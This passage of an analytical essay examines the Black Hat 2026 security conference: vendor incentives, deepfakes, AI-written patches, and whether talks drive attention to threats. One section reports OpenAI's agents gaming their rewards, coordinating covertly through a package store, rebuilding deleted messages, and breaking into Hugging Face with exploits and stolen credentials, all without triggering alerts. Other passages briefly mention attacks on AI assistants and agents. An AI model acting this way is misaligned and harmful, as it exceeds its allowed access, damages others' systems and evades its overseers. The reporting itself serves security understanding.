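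### Vendors, deepfakes and human risk

Companies also have a commercial reason to present attacks that they sell a remedy for. Of the ten talks Rousseau lists under attacks on agents, at least seven came from security companies, with two each from Check Point and Zenity and one each from Novee, Rein Security and Rubrik. In the week of Elad Meged's briefing on coding agents, his employer Novee extended its automated security testing product to mobile apps, according to Help Net Security's *Top product launches at Black Hat USA 2026* (2026).

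This doesn't make Meged's findings less true. But nobody has an equally obvious product to sell against membership inference, because a company can't add differential privacy, the main defence, to a finished model. If security companies supply most of the speakers, fewer people will present attacks that no product defends against.

Deepfakes do not fit this explanation well. Forrester wrote that human risk "barely registered" at Black Hat in 2026, and that deepfakes and social engineering, in which an attacker manipulates a person instead of a machine, also got little attention. Yet the first item on Help Net Security's list of launches is a defense against deepfakes from BlackCloak, which lets executives and their families check that a caller is who they claim to be. BlackCloak had a remedy to sell and timed its launch for the conference, but this did not make deepfakes a main subject there.

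Forrester's remark describes the general mood but overstates the absence. Black Hat still had a Human Factors track, and *The Sessions I'm Genuinely Excited About at Black Hat 2026 (Adam's version)* (Shostack, 2026) recommended that track's talk on how an organisation's security culture fades over time. Fred Heiding and Chris Inglis also covered AI-driven social engineering. The week's most discussed session may have drawn attention away from these talks.

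Vendors' interests may also affect which part of a problem people discuss. The company 1Password reported at the conference that only 26% of patches written by language models fully removed the flaw without changing the program's intended behavior. More than half left a way to exploit the flaw, introduced a new one, or both. Forrester noticed that many exhibitors still focused on telling customers what to fix, while start-ups showed most of the products that check whether a fix worked.

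### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

The most discussed session was the keynote by Michael Dalton and Eric Wallace of OpenAI on how the company's own agents had broken into Hugging Face. According to Forrester, OpenAI had given experimental models difficult tasks, some of them impossible. When the agents got stuck, they looked for shortcuts to their reward. They had no direct internet access, but they could reach Artifactory, a store of software packages that was connected to the internet.

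The agents began using Artifactory as a message board by leaving files there for one another. As more agents joined, they helped each other finish their tasks. Their activity then escalated, and they tricked a server into making requests on their behalf, exploited a flaw in Artifactory that its maker didn't know about, used compromised credentials and ran commands remotely. The investigation also found that they had identified two previously unknown flaws in Hugging Face's systems. OpenAI deleted the messages at one point, but the agents rebuilt the board within days.

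None of this set off an alert. OpenAI later worked out what had happened from an enormous volume of logs, and Forrester doubts that most companies would have the computing power to do the same. Dalton told the audience that "AI-orchestrated, fully automated offensive attacks are real now", and said that OpenAI was slowing its research to improve security. Forrester objected to the speakers' description of the attack as an "unintended side effect", arguing that the agents' incentives, tools and surroundings had produced it.

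This incident isn't adversarial machine learning under Vassilev and colleagues' definition, because no attacker manipulated OpenAI's models. The agents got into Hugging Face through ordinary software flaws and stolen credentials. The AI was the attacker, as with the 2024 phishing bot, but unlike these agents, that bot did what its operator wanted.

The incident deserved its prominence. Arent called it an "existence proof" for fully automated attacks, and one case is enough to show that they are possible. But it is not enough to predict how often they will happen, especially from criminals, who may not be able to run large numbers of experimental models. Other speakers were less careful to distinguish whether such attacks are possible from how common they will be. Levi Gundert of Recorded Future said defenders had "six to 12 months" before attacks would overwhelm them. Recorded Future sells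 threat intelligence and belongs to Mastercard, which published Fowler's article.

### Whether AI as the attacker crowded out attacks on AI

Talks on using AI for security work don't seem to have replaced talks on attacking AI. The 2025 list contains at least 12 sessions on using AI or machine learning for security work, and the 9 on attacking or protecting AI systems. Rousseau names 29 of the 35 talks she counts for 2026, and of those, 12 are on using AI for security work and 15 are on attacking or protecting it. If the six unnamed talks were all on using AI, the 2026 figures would be 18 and 15.

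The tool talks also shifted less towards attack than the doubling Semgrep found might suggest. By a similar hand count, about 6 of the 12 talks in 2025 concerned finding flaws or writing malware, compared with 7 of the 12 in 2026. The two results are compatible because Semgrep pooled three conferences and relied on vocabulary, but the doubling may have happened mostly outside Black Hat's briefings.

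The tools' capabilities changed more noticeably. In 2025 one team used language models to fill gaps in the rules of an existing code scanner. In 2026 researchers from the Chinese company Tencent presented an automated system that had found more than 100 flaws in Chrome and Android. That year a team from the University of California, Riverside also described how language models had helped turn Linux flaws into working attacks. Vendors reported similar findings outside the briefings. Virtualization Review's *Black Hat USA 2026 Research Roundup* (2026) summarises studies released around the event in which AI mostly made familiar attacks faster.

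This change can't explain the absence of evasion, inference and extraction, because they were already missing from the 2024 list of Black Hat talks. BSidesLV still had two talks on evasion that year, Valente's on hidden network traffic and Harriet Farlow's on getting past face recognition and other surveillance systems in a casino. The cheaper conference seems to have kept covering a subject that Black Hat had largely dropped.

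Some talks may have competed for the same audience. At noon on 5 August 2026, a visitor had to choose between a talk on Kettle's system for inventing new web attacks, one on stealing credentials through AI agents, and one on the security of AI browsers. Arent attended six briefings, counting OpenAI's session, and three were about breaking into AI agents or assistants. At least one visitor therefore easily found such talks in a week when much of the discussion was about AI as the attacker.

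### Attention, events or money

AI dominated Black Hat in 2026, but this doesn't show that the conference made people pay attention to AI. The conference may have been reacting to new products and incidents, or its speakers and audience may both have followed investors' money. Each explanation predicts a different order of events.

| Explanation | What comes first | What should follow |
|---|---|---|
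| Conferences direct attention | A talk | More research, fixes and spending than on similar subjects that the board rejected |
| Conferences mirror events | A product launch or an incident | Talks about it |
| Both follow money | Investment | Products and talks, even where there are few incidents |

The dates suggest that events outside the conferences drew attention to language models in general. ChatGPT was released first, then Greshake's preprint appeared, and the Black Hat talk came after both. OpenAI's keynote also followed the attack it described. It seems very unlikely that companies would have ignored language models if Black Hat had rejected every talk about them.

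Semgrep gives some examples in the other direction, where speakers anticipated later attacks. Speakers at BSidesLV in 2025 had already named several attacks on the Model Context Protocol, a standard way of connecting models to tools, and Candid Wuest had described malware that uses AI for planning. A wave of attacks through software packages followed, and in some of them the attackers used AI tools to look for programmers' credentials. This doesn't show that the talks caused the attacks, because the criminals could have had the same idea without hearing them.

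SiliconANGLE's *Finding big money for AI and a smaller world for security* (2026) describes "million-dollar booths for overfunded agentic security startups", and Forrester saw large booths from companies that had launched publicly only a few months earlier. Jason English, who wrote the SiliconANGLE article, discloses that several companies he mentions, including Straiker, are clients of his firm, and that the event paid for his attendance. His complaint about overfunding goes against those clients' interests, which makes it somewhat more credible.

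These start-ups must have raised their money before August 2026, so the investment can't have been a response to that month's talks. It could have been a response to the talks of August 2025, when Nassi and Bargury attacked Google's and Microsoft's assistants. Because the conference takes place every year, an investment made in winter comes after one set of talks and before the next, so its timing alone can't show whether the talks lead to investment or investment leads to the talks.

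Money is also a poor explanation for the subjects of individual talks. In 2025 a start-up, a laboratory at Tencent and a group of university researchers each gave a talk on the false alarms that automated code checkers raise or the flaws they miss. Semgrep, which sells a product for this problem, notes that the three groups had very different incentives. The groups probably chose the subject because they had all run into the same problem.

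The effect of talks on fixes is hard to judge from dates for a different reason, which is that a talk can influence a company before it takes place. A vendor that knows a researcher will present in August has a deadline. Google learned of Nassi's findings, and Microsoft repaired the flaw behind ChatMate, well before the talks, so a simple comparison of dates would suggest that the talks contributed to neither repair. Measuring this effect would require comparing how quickly vendors fix reported flaws when a conference talk is scheduled and when none is.

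Black Hat could supply the best evidence of how much a conference affects which threats get attention. Its review board rejects some proposals that are nearly as good as the ones it accepts. If the accepted subjects later attracted more papers, products and CVE records than the narrowly rejected ones, the difference would be a fair estimate of the conference's influence. The comparison would require the board's scores, which are not part of the public programme, and would have to account for rejected speakers who presented at DEF CON or BSidesLV the same week.

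Outsiders could run a simpler test with the videos. Black Hat makes its recordings free to the public months after the conference, long after press coverage has ended. If a talk itself persuades people that a threat matters, interest in its subject should rise again when the video appears. Researchers could look for that second rise using Cohen's collection of schedules, which already covers eleven years of talks, and add the dates of product launches, incidents and investments to see which usually came first.
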